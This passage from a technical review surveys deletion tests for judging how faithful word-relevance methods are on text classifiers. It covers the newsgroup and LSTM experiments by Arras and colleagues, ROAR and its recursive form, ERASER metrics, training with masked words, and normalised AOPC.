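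A tester has to decide how to remove a word and what to measure afterward. The tester can replace the word's embedding with zeros, which leaves a gap in the text, or cut the word and close the gap. The measure can be the class score, the probability, or the share of texts that the classifier still gets right. Studies differ in these choices, so their numbers are hard to compare directly.

### From flipped pixels to deleted words

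The idea comes from image classification. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, flipped the pixels of two-colour images in order of relevance. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the procedure to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015). They replaced the most relevant square of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, then the next, until they had replaced 100 squares (15.7% of the image). They did this for 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and repeated the random replacement ten times.

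To reduce each curve to one number, they introduced the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop in the output over all steps:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x^{(k)})$ is the output after $k$ removals, $L$ is the number of removals, and the angle brackets denote the average over all inputs. In the three-word post with two removals, LRP removes "orbit" and then "the", giving drops of 0, 2 and 2.3 and an AOPC of 1.43. SA removes "the" first and then either of the others, giving an AOPC of 0.87 or −0.3, depending on the coin toss. Testers stop before the third removal because every order ends at the same empty text, so it would add nothing to the comparison.

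LRP had the largest AOPC on all three collections of photographs. On one of them, SUN397, SA did worse than removing squares at random. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between SUN397 and MIT Places, the collection the classifier was trained on. A gradient describes how the classifier behaves close to one image, and training had done little to shape that behaviour for unfamiliar kinds of images. With the same classifier, SA beat random removal on photographs from MIT Places, at least for the first steps.

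Samek and colleagues also argue that the test gives LRP no unfair advantage, because nothing in it refers to the conservation of relevance. That seems right, but all five had helped develop LRP, and several later ran the text experiments described next, so results from other groups are stronger evidence.

### Three experiments on newsgroup posts

Arras and colleagues extended the test to text in their shorter newsgroup paper, with two experiments on one convolutional network. In the longer paper, they added a third experiment and two more networks. The three networks differ in whether their filters cover one, two or three consecutive words, and each classifies about 80% of test posts correctly. Like the other networks in this line of work, they are no longer current.

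The experiments used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words after preprocessing. The networks took at most the first 400 words of a post as input, so deleting up to 50 words removed as much as half of the shortest posts and an eighth of the longest inputs. To delete a word, Arras and colleagues set its embedding to zero. They computed the relevance scores once, on the intact post, and did not update them after deletions. They tracked accuracy, the share of posts classified correctly.

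For comparison, they also deleted words at random and averaged over ten runs. This baseline is essential, because accuracy can only move one way from its starting point. If every post in a group starts out correct, almost any damage lowers the accuracy, and if every post starts out wrong, almost any damage raises it. The random curve shows how much of the movement comes from damage alone. (Some rare words had no embedding and were zeros to begin with, so deleting them did nothing. When Arras and colleagues left such words out of the random draw, the curve hardly changed.)

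The first experiment started with correctly classified posts and removed the most relevant words first, to isolate the words that support the right answer. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP. With SA, accuracy stayed clearly higher than with LRP but fell well below the level for random deletion, so SA does find influential words.

The second experiment started with misclassified posts. It still scored words by their relevance to the true class, and it deleted the least relevant words first. A good method should give the lowest scores to words that count against the true class, so that deleting them lets the network classify the post correctly. LRP raised accuracy the most, while SA did worse than random deletion.

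That failure is expected from SA's definition, and Arras and colleagues found that most of its lowest scores were zero. In these networks, a word that gives no filter its strongest response has a gradient of exactly zero, and blanking it out usually leaves every filter's maximum unchanged. Suppose a 200-word post contains 60 such words. SA can then use all 50 deletions on words that have no effect, while random deletion will sometimes remove a word that opposes the true class. The result is therefore weak evidence about SA's ability to find influential words, which the first experiment measures.

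LRP's success in the second experiment was less of a foregone conclusion. Negative scores need not have pointed to words whose removal helps.

The third experiment also used misclassified posts, but the target class was the network's wrong answer. The words that most supported that answer were deleted first, to isolate the evidence behind the mistake. LRP again raised accuracy the most. Accuracy is a demanding measure here because there are twenty classes, and a post that loses its support for one wrong answer may move to another, which is still an error.

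The curves also depended on the network. In the first experiment, accuracy fell more steeply for the networks with filters of two or three words than for the one with one-word filters, whichever method chose the words to delete. Arras and colleagues suggest that deleting a word also spoils the phrases around it. Because of such differences, they compared methods only within one network.

In the published version of the longer paper, Arras and colleagues compared the LRP and SA rankings on 1,165 posts about space, medicine and computer graphics, using the two-word network. The two methods agreed on the top word in 81.9% of posts, the top two words in 42.6%, the top three in 15.8% and the top four in 4.0%. Much of LRP's lead in the first experiment must therefore come from words below the very top.

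The newsgroup experiments do not include gradient × input, an obvious alternative to LRP. The two methods give nearly the same scores on this kind of network, so distinguishing them requires a network on which their scores differ.

### Film reviews and LSTMs

LSTMs are such networks, because of their gates and activation functions. In their first LSTM study, Arras and colleagues tested their five-class network for film reviews. They kept the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words and zeroed out up to five words in each. As with newsgroup posts, LRP did best in both directions, and SA did worse than random when the least relevant words were deleted first. A version of LRP that shares the bias's relevance among the inputs did slightly worse than the version that does not. However, SA was still the only other attribution method they tested.

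In their 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues tested many more methods on the same network and sentences. They removed one, two and three words per sentence, this time by cutting the words and closing the gap. Setting the embeddings to zero gave similar results. The target class was always the true class. The network classifies only 46.3% of full sentences correctly, so the correctly classified and misclassified groups each contained hundreds of sentences.

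They reported results on a relative scale. Let $\Delta$ be the average change in accuracy that a ranking produces. Then

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta_{\text{method}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}{\Delta_{\text{occlusion}} - \Delta_{\text{random}}}$$

where "occlusion" is the version that records the change in the target class's probability. If random deletion cost 10 points of accuracy, occlusion 50 and some method 30, the method would score 50. Arras and colleagues chose occlusion as the upper mark because it computes its scores in nearly the same way as the test evaluates them.

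| Method | Correct sentences, most relevant first | Misclassified sentences, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 0 | 0 |
| SA | 35 | −18 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional split | 15 | 11 |
| LRP, split by absolute values | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, equal split | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Occlusion by class score | 96 | 50 |
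| Occlusion by probability | 100 | 100 |

The newsgroup papers did not compare LRP with gradient × input. Here LRP beats gradient × input by 97 to 66 and by 49 to 31, so the backward pass contributes something that the plain gradient does not, at least on this network.

However, LRP has this advantage only under the "signal takes all" rule, which gives gates no relevance (called LRP-all in the paper). Of the three other ways to split the relevance, two did no better than deleting words at random. Someone who had tested LRP only with an equal split would have concluded that it does not work on LSTMs.

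Small differences in the first column mean little because the standard deviations there run up to 16 points. LRP, contextual decomposition and both kinds of occlusion are effectively tied there. In the second column the standard deviations are below 5, so LRP's lead over contextual decomposition looks more reliable. LRP also takes less computation, since it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, while occlusion and contextual decomposition need a separate forward pass for every word. The scale does not show how many points of accuracy each method gained or lost.

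The two kinds of occlusion blank out the same words but differ in the second column, 50 against 100, because occlusion by class score measures only the change in the true class's score. Suppose a misclassified sentence has a score of 1 for the true class and 2 for a rival class. Blanking out word A raises both scores by 0.5, so the network still picks the rival. Blanking out word B leaves the true class at 1 and lowers the rival to 0.5, so the network gets the sentence right. Occlusion by class score gives A a relevance of −0.5 and B a relevance of 0, so A is deleted first. Occlusion by probability gives A a relevance of 0 and B a relevance of −0.35, so B is deleted first.

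Accuracy depends on which class scores highest, but ranking words by a single class score ignores the scores of the other classes. LRP, gradient × input and contextual decomposition all explain a single class score, so in the second column it is fairer to compare them with occlusion by class score. LRP's 49 is nearly the same as that method's 50.

### A contrary result and its cause

Ancona and colleagues judged LRP much less favourably on networks with gates. They trained an LSTM on IMDB film reviews of up to 500 words, and it classified 87.3% of test reviews correctly. Their test removes words at random rather than in order of relevance. It draws 100 sets of $n$ words from a review, removes each set, and computes the correlation between the change in the output and the sum of the relevance scores in the set. They repeated this for set sizes from one word to about 80% of the text, and averaged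 the results over a thousand reviews.

This test uses more of the information in the scores than a deletion curve does, because the curve depends only on the order of the words. Doubling the relevance of the top word would leave the curve unchanged but could change the correlation.

They concluded that LRP with the epsilon rule fails when a network uses sigmoid functions, as the gates of an LSTM do, and that DeepLIFT should not be used where a network multiplies signals together. Both problems come from the way they handled gates, with ordinary gradients at every multiplication. Their own example of a function that multiplies two signals shows the effect on DeepLIFT:

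$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the output is 4. DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives each input a relevance of 4, for a total of 8. An LSTM multiplies signals at every word, so such errors can accumulate over a long review. In LRP, the sigmoid's large ratios near zero also concentrate the relevance on a few inputs.

The rule that gives gates no relevance avoids both problems, and Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that LRP with this rule has produced interesting results on LSTMs. Their objection is that the rule does not fit their formula for modified gradients, so it needs special code. The two groups essentially agree that LRP works on an LSTM with a suitable gate rule and breaks down without one, and the near-random scores of three LRP versions in the 2019 comparison support this. However, the tests differ too much for the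 IMDB result to confirm or refute the score of 97.

Ancona and colleagues also deleted pixels in ranked order from the image of a handwritten zero. Occlusion's ranking lowered the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the ranking from integrated gradients had lowered it more. When two curves cross like this, the winner depends on where the tester stops. Testers stopped after three words in the LSTM comparison and after 50 in the newsgroup experiments.

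### Removing features instead of words

In *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018) object to deleting words at all, because deleting a word also breaks the phrases it forms with its neighbours, so the effect is not due to that word alone. They removed parts of the network's internal representation instead. In one experiment, they added up the relevance of each embedding dimension over all words in a text, then set the most relevant dimensions to zero throughout the text. This tests the relevance of dimensions rather than of the words shown in a heat map, but the scores come from the same methods.

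Their network was convolutional, with filters of three, four and five words, and one of its tasks was to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Their SA is the raw gradient with its sign, not the squared gradient. The table gives the percentage accuracy on reviews the network had classified correctly, so lower figures mean a method found more of the important dimensions.

| Dimensions removed | Positive: random | Positive: signed gradient | Positive: LRP | Negative: random | Negative: signed gradient | Negative: LRP |
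|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 44.5 | 99.05 | 98.40 | 99.05 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 97.9 | 6.7 | 96.6 | 98.85 | 97.7 |
| 150 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 2.1 | 92.35 | 98.05 | 95.65 |

LRP's lead is very large on positive reviews. On negative reviews it almost disappears, and removing 100 or 150 random dimensions harms the classifier more than removing the ones LRP ranks as most relevant. Xiong and colleagues conclude that LRP is better at finding relevant features, but their results support this only for positive reviews.

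They do not explain the asymmetry. The network may default to "negative" when it has no evidence, since a two-class network must still output one of its classes. Removing evidence would then turn positive reviews into errors and leave negative ones correct, however good the ranking is. Accuracy also fell much more for one class on Rabobank's customer reports, which the network sorted by financial risk. Removing 150 dimensions by LRP cut accuracy to 6.02% on low-risk customers but only to 89% on high-risk ones. A default class would fit both datasets, but this explanation is a guess, and it does not obviously account for the effect of random removal, which hurt positive and negative Yelp reviews about equally.

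The signed gradient's poor results are easier to explain. It ignores the values in the embedding, which can be negative. If the gradient for one dimension is 2 and its value is −1, that dimension lowers the class score by about 2, yet the signed gradient counts it as evidence for the class. Multiplying by the value, as LRP and gradient × input do, corrects the sign.

Xiong and colleagues also removed whole filters, which nearly closed the gap between the signed gradient and LRP. After they removed the seven most relevant filters, accuracy on Yelp reviews was 63% with filters ranked by the signed gradient and 59.7% with filters ranked by LRP, compared with 99.3% after random removal. Because of the ReLU, filter outputs are usually not negative, so the gradient's sign is right without correction. If that is why the gap narrowed, much of LRP's advantage over the signed gradient in this study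 comes from the multiplication, as may also be true in the newsgroup experiments.

On a third dataset, complaints to a US consumer finance agency, they removed the dimensions that best separated one class from another. They began with 415 complaints that the network had correctly assigned to "bank account or service". When they removed the 150 dimensions with the highest LRP relevance for that class, 124 complaints stayed correct and 37 moved to "credit reporting". When they instead ranked dimensions by the difference in relevance between the two classes, 105 stayed correct and 100 moved to "credit reporting". As with occlusion by probability on the LSTM, a score that takes the other class into account is a better guide to changing the decision.

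### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Later work replaced these home-made measures with standard ones. The most widely used come from a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, which covers seven datasets with human highlights. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when those words are gone, and sufficiency is the drop when nothing else is left:

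$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

A good result is high comprehensiveness, which means the prediction depended on the words, and low sufficiency, which means the words were enough by themselves.

If the only other class always scores 0, the probability of sci.space for the three-word post is 0.69. Removing LRP's top word, "orbit", lowers the probability to 0.23, so comprehensiveness is 0.46. Keeping only "orbit" raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.88, so sufficiency is −0.19. A negative value means the model assigns the class a higher probability given the fragment than given the full text, here because "patient" is gone. SA's top word, "the", has a comprehensiveness of 0.07 and a sufficiency of 0.12, so SA does worse than LRP on both measures.

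The two measures can also disagree. If either "orbit" or "shuttle" alone is enough to give a post its full probability, keeping only "orbit" preserves that probability, so the word has perfect sufficiency. But its comprehensiveness is zero, because removing it leaves "shuttle" in place and the probability doesn't change.

Both measures require a cut-off for how many words count as top-ranked, so DeYoung and colleagues also average each measure over cut-offs at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words. They call these averages AOPC scores, after the image version. Percentages, unlike a fixed number of words, adjust for the length of the text. The averages also differ from the early newsgroup tests in that they track the probability of whichever class the model predicted. They can therefore be computed without true labels, and they register a loss of confidence even when the decision stays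 the same.

The benchmark's first results compare gradients, LIME, random scores and attention weights (numbers that control how much some networks draw on each word), but not LRP. The classifiers were LSTMs, most of them built on top of BERT. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews it scored 0.187, against 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. LIME has some of the same advantage as occlusion here, since it fits its scores to the model's outputs on altered texts, and the test also uses altered texts. Attention agreed best with the human highlights on the same reviews, so the most plausible scores were not the most faithful by this measure.

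Sufficiency sometimes ranked the methods differently. On a fact-checking dataset, gradients beat random scores on comprehensiveness, 0.059 to 0.034, but lost to them on sufficiency, 0.136 to 0.122 (lower is better). On articles about clinical trials, the words that gradients ranked highest had a sufficiency of −0.138, so the classifier was more confident on those scattered fragments than on the complete articles. Removing distracting words could have raised its confidence, as it does with "patient", or the classifier might respond unpredictably to fragments unlike anything in its training data.

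## Why a deletion score can mislead

A deletion score can't distinguish the loss of evidence from a classifier's erratic response to a text with missing words. Deletion scores are also better for attribution methods that resemble the test, and they depend on the model as well as on the relevance scores. One recent version gives a method a better score for keeping more words. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems, but each remedy has a drawback.

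### Damage or lost evidence

Deleting a word removes its contribution, but it also produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. In 2018, Poerner and colleagues raised this objection to the early newsgroup experiments, noting that the deletions leave syntactically broken texts, which may introduce artefacts.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large the damage can be, using an image classifier with an accuracy of 76.68%. Replacing a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the evidence was still in the images, but the original network couldn't use it because it had never seen such images.

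Comparing each method with random deletion, as the early text experiments did, corrects for only some of this damage, because two methods can leave different kinds of gaps. One may remove scattered function words and the other a whole phrase, and one kind of gap may disrupt the classifier more than the other.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that the objection needs a better justification. They point out that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop is clear, because the tester removed some words and the output changed. The problem lies in what determines the model's response to a gap. Suppose someone trains BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then explains the label of "gorgeous" by replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol. The word's relevance is the output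 for "gorgeous" minus the output for a lone mask symbol. The training data for this task never included a lone mask symbol, so the second output depends largely on the model's starting weights and training settings. Another training run could give "gorgeous" a different relevance even if the model had learned exactly the same thing about the word.

People expect relevance scores to reflect what a model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call scores that break this expectation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. They apply the same criticism to deletion scores.

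Some ways of removing words lower a model's accuracy more than others. Hase and colleagues removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random and used the loss of accuracy to measure how unfamiliar the resulting text was to the model. They tested BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, on film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset) and on pairs of sentences where the task is to decide how the two are logically related (SNLI). Inserting the mask symbol and blocking the model's attention to the removed words lowered accuracy the least. On film reviews, zeroing the embeddings lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting the mask symbol did, and cutting words out lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over plausible replacement words from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best approach.

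The early text experiments also zeroed embeddings or deleted words, but they used a different kind of network, so these figures don't apply to them directly. On Arras and colleagues' LSTM, zeroing and deleting gave similar results.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester uses an attribution method to score the parts of every input in the training and test sets, then removes the highest-scored 10% of each input. The tester trains a new model from scratch on the altered training set, measures its accuracy on the altered test set, and repeats this with larger shares removed. Because the new models were trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy should mean that the removed parts contained useful information.

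On images, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking when the network was retrained, although both had seemed to work without retraining. Two methods that combine the gradients of 15 noisy copies of an image, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so removing scattered pixels may leave most of it in place.

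ROAR tests retrained models rather than the model that the relevance scores were meant to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if a retrained model does worse, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. According to *GANMEX* (2020), a paper also about images, a deletion test measures one particular model, whereas ROAR measures a series of new models and so indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset.

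An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used in support of ROAR shows why this matters. Each input has 16 features, which they generated as

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. Only the first four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. They removed the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative features started to go.

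Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong answer. But all 16 features contain the noise $\eta$, which is much larger than the signal in the four informative ones. The other 12 are therefore suppressor variables, like the word "unsubscribe" in the mail footer. A linear model will generally use them to subtract the noise, so removing them takes away something it relies on. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, while the test without retraining comes closer to showing which features the original model used.

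### Redundant words and recursive ROAR

ROAR can also mislead when evidence is redundant. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A model may rely entirely on "great", and a faithful method will then give "liked" a low score. Once "great" is removed, a retrained model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high and the faithful method scores poorly.

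Recursive ROAR addresses this by recomputing the scores after every round. The tester masks the top 10% of words, trains a new model, scores the remaining words with that model, masks another 10%, and so on. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should give "liked" a high score, and the tester masks it in the next round.

Madsen and colleagues summarise the resulting curve by measuring the area between it and the curve for random masking. They express this as a percentage of the largest possible area, which a method would reach if its first removals took away all the information in the words. Random masking scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. They tested an LSTM with an attention layer and RoBERTa on eight datasets. The table shows three of these: film reviews (IMDB), the sentence pairs of SNLI, and bAbI-3, a set of artificial stories with questions.

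| Dataset and model | Gradient length | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 29.8 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 25.4 | 16.9 | 35.1 | not tested |
| SNLI, LSTM | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 36.5 |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 50.7 | 41.0 | 56.7 | not tested |
| bAbI-3, LSTM | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 77.7 |
| bAbI-3, RoBERTa | 34.0 | 22.4 | −27.9 | not tested |

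No method scores best on every task and model. On SNLI, integrated gradients is worse than random for the LSTM but the best of the three for RoBERTa. The gradient length, a close relative of sensitivity analysis (SA), is nearly useless on IMDB with the LSTM but beats gradient × input on bAbI-3 with both models. Some of the bAbI-3 figures are very uncertain. For example, the confidence interval for −27.9 runs from about −77 to −10. Madsen and colleagues, who did not test LRP, conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so they can't recommend any one method.

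The comparison is also more favorable to SA than the early deletion tests were, because it ranks words by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. A word that strongly opposes the class is then as likely to be deleted first as one that strongly supports it, whichever method produced the scores.

Retraining introduces a new problem called class leakage. The relevance scores explain the true label, so a method may mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones, for instance in "not bad". The retrained model can then learn that any remaining "bad" indicates a positive review. Accuracy may even rise as more words are masked, as it did slightly for RoBERTa on bAbI-3 at 60% masking. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

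Retraining also takes a lot of computing time. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Recursive ROAR needs a new model for every step and every attribution method. Madsen and colleagues consider this feasible for models the size of RoBERTa but difficult for large language models.

### Training the model to expect gaps

Another approach is to train a single model on texts with and without gaps, then run the ordinary deletion test on that same model. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, and this copy keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Over six datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points. Accuracy on texts with gaps improved by up to 22.9 points, and the way the words were removed mattered much less.

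The new training also changed how methods ranked in the deletion tests. On SNLI with ordinary BERT models, LIME had a sufficiency of 20.0 points, while Anchors, which searches for a small set of words that nearly always preserves the prediction, had 11.9 (lower is better). On the models trained with gaps, LIME did better, with 27.1 against 31.0 for Anchors. At least some rankings therefore depend on how the model handles unfamiliar texts.

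Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this approach further. They left half of each batch intact and masked a random share of the words, anywhere from none to all, in each text of the other half. They fine-tuned RoBERTa this way on 16 datasets and found no loss of accuracy on intact texts. They also tested the models on texts with every word masked, where the best strategy is to guess the most common class. The new models matched the accuracy of that strategy, while ordinary fine-tuned models fell below it.

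A model trained on texts with randomly masked words may still mishandle texts masked by an attribution method, because the method doesn't choose words at random. Madsen and colleagues therefore added a statistical check. It records the values inside the network for randomly masked validation texts, then tests whether the values for texts masked by an attribution method could come from the same distribution. Only models trained with masking passed consistently. A pass means only that the check found no evidence that the inputs were unfamiliar to the model.

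They then ran a deletion test, recomputing the scores after each step. The table shows the area between each method's curve and the random curve on SST-2, in percentage points. It includes unsigned versions of the scores, which rank words by the size of their scores and ignore the sign.

| Method | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | not applicable | 12.2 |
| Gradient × input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
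| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 16.6 |
| Direct search for the best order | 56.4 | not applicable |

Using signed scores greatly improves the deletion results of occlusion and integrated gradients. Deleting words in signed order removes the supporting words first and leaves the opposing ones, which can push the model into the wrong class. Signed gradient × input does worse than random here, so signs don't help if they are often wrong.

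This remedy avoids repeated retraining, and the model tested can be the one deployed. However, it can't test a model already trained in the ordinary way. It also needs a model that learned to handle mask symbols in pretraining, and fine-tuning takes roughly twice as many passes through the data. Training the larger version of RoBERTa was sometimes unstable on two of the artificial datasets.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs have since moved the masking from fine-tuning to pretraining. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked words in 1.2 trillion tokens of text, with anywhere from none to all of the words masked. It came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. It is hard to tell from this comparison how much masking alone reduced performance, because Steerling-8B also used less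 computation and had other constraints meant to make it interpretable.

### When the test is also a method

Occlusion scored better than every gradient-based method in the table above, which Madsen and colleagues expected, since masking words now works properly. But the deletion test may also favor occlusion, because its first step is the same calculation that occlusion uses to score a word. No other method can beat occlusion at that step, provided that the test and occlusion use the same output and the same kind of blank.

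Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, make this point precise. Let $m(x, e)$ be the score that a metric gives to an explanation $e$ of the input $x$, with higher scores being better. The explanation $e^*$ solves the metric if

$$m(x, e^*) \ge m(x, e)$$

for every possible explanation $e$. They prove that occlusion solves two metrics in the deletion family. One checks whether removing the top word changes the model's decision. The other compares the order of the relevance scores with the order of the drops when each word is deleted alone. For the second metric the proof is immediate, because occlusion's scores are those drops.

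Occlusion misses redundant evidence, so it doesn't solve metrics that remove several words, such as comprehensiveness. But computing comprehensiveness requires only the model and a ranking, so a program can search for a ranking that scores well. Zhou and Shah use beam search, which builds rankings one word at a time. At each step, it tries adding each remaining word to each partial ranking and keeps only the few results that score best. This is the direct search that scored 56.4 on SST-2.

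Even crude searches can score well. Hase and colleagues let each method run the model about 1,000 times per text. One baseline, random search, tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the metric. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A better search starts from ten random sets, makes small changes to each, and keeps only the changes that improve the score. It was the only method that consistently beat random search, and on one dataset its comprehensiveness was 20.8 points higher than LIME's.

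Whether this is a problem depends on what the metric is used for. If a user wants to know which words the model can't do without, the metric measures that directly, and searching for the words with the best score makes sense. Hase and colleagues recommend this search, but only for models trained on text with gaps. They explain that with ordinary models it is easier to find sets of words that push confidence to 0 or 1. On SNLI, random search had a sufficiency score (lower is better) of −1.5 points with ordinary models and 15.4 with models trained on gaps. Much of its success on ordinary models therefore came from their odd behaviour on fragments.

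If a deletion score is only an indirect sign of faithfulness, a high score is weak evidence that a method is faithful when the method optimises that score. A ranking found by search also doesn't show how much each word matters, so it can't be used to predict how far the output will fall when a particular word is deleted.

The objection cannot be fully resolved within deletion testing. Testers can treat occlusion or a search as the top of the scale instead of ranking it with the other methods, as Arras and colleagues did when they set occlusion to 100 on their LSTM scale. This makes comparisons between the remaining methods fairer, although LIME keeps some of its advantage. However, testers can then no longer use the test to judge whether occlusion is faithful.

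### The same score can be perfect or poor

A search for the best ranking has another use, because it shows how high a score can go. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, illustrate why this matters with two linear models, each of which takes four inputs that are all equal to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4$$

$$f_2 = 0.0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4$$

Both outputs are 1. The models are linear, so the correct relevance scores are the weights. To compute comprehensiveness, Edin and colleagues remove the inputs from most to least relevant and average the drop over all four steps. For $f_1$, the drops are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. For $f_2$, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.90. For sufficiency, they remove the least relevant inputs first, so lower is better. The averages are 0.50 for $f_1$ and 0.35 for $f_2$.

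The relevance scores are perfect in both cases, yet $f_2$ scores better on both measures because its output depends mostly on one input. Even a flawed ranking for $f_2$ can score better than the perfect one for $f_1$. If a method puts $x_3$ first but reverses the order of the other three, the drops are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 1, and comprehensiveness is 0.80.

Interactions between inputs can have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues also compare a model that responds if either input in a pair is present with one that needs both:

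$$f_3 = 0.7(x_1 \lor x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \lor x_4)$$

$$f_4 = 0.7(x_1 \land x_2) + 0.3(x_3 \land x_4)$$

For $f_3$, the first removal never changes the output, so the best possible comprehensiveness is 0.60. For $f_4$, removing one input from each pair eliminates the whole output, so even the worst possible removal order scores 0.65. The worst explanation of $f_4$ therefore scores higher than the best explanation of $f_3$.

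The highest possible deletion score varies widely between real models. Edin and colleagues tried every possible order of removing words from 339 Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would therefore be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model.

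Their remedy is to rescale each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text:

$$\text{normalised AOPC} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}$$

The perfect rankings for $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. The flawed ranking for $f_2$ gets a comprehensiveness of $(0.80 - 0.35)/(0.90 - 0.35)$, or 0.82.

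Finding the limits takes the most computation. The words in a 12-word text can be ranked in about 479 million ways, so for longer texts Edin and colleagues use beam search, once for each limit. With $N$ words and $B$ partial rankings kept at each step, this takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model, compared with $N$ for an ordinary deletion test. Keeping five rankings was enough on most datasets, and a 512-token text then took about ten minutes on a powerful graphics processor. On AG-News, a collection of news articles, they had to keep 1,000. They suspect that some words there matter only in combination, and that a narrow search therefore discards the right ranking too early.

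The table shows how normalisation changes the rankings of twelve models and eight attribution methods. It gives the Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after normalisation, where 1 means that the order stayed the same.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
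| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation mostly preserves the ranking of methods on a given model. The ranking for a single text can't change, because every method has the same lowest and highest possible scores. Rankings based on averages over many texts can change slightly, since normalisation gives more weight to texts with a narrow range of possible scores. The ranking of models changes much more, except for sufficiency on SNLI.

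The early comparisons of LRP and SA are fairly safe from this objection because Arras and colleagues compared methods only within one network. Claims that one model is easier to explain than another are more vulnerable to it. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare unnormalised scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The objection matters less than usual for that study, because Hase and colleagues took the lower scores of models trained with gaps to mean that high scores had been too easy to reach on ordinary models, not that the explanations were worse.

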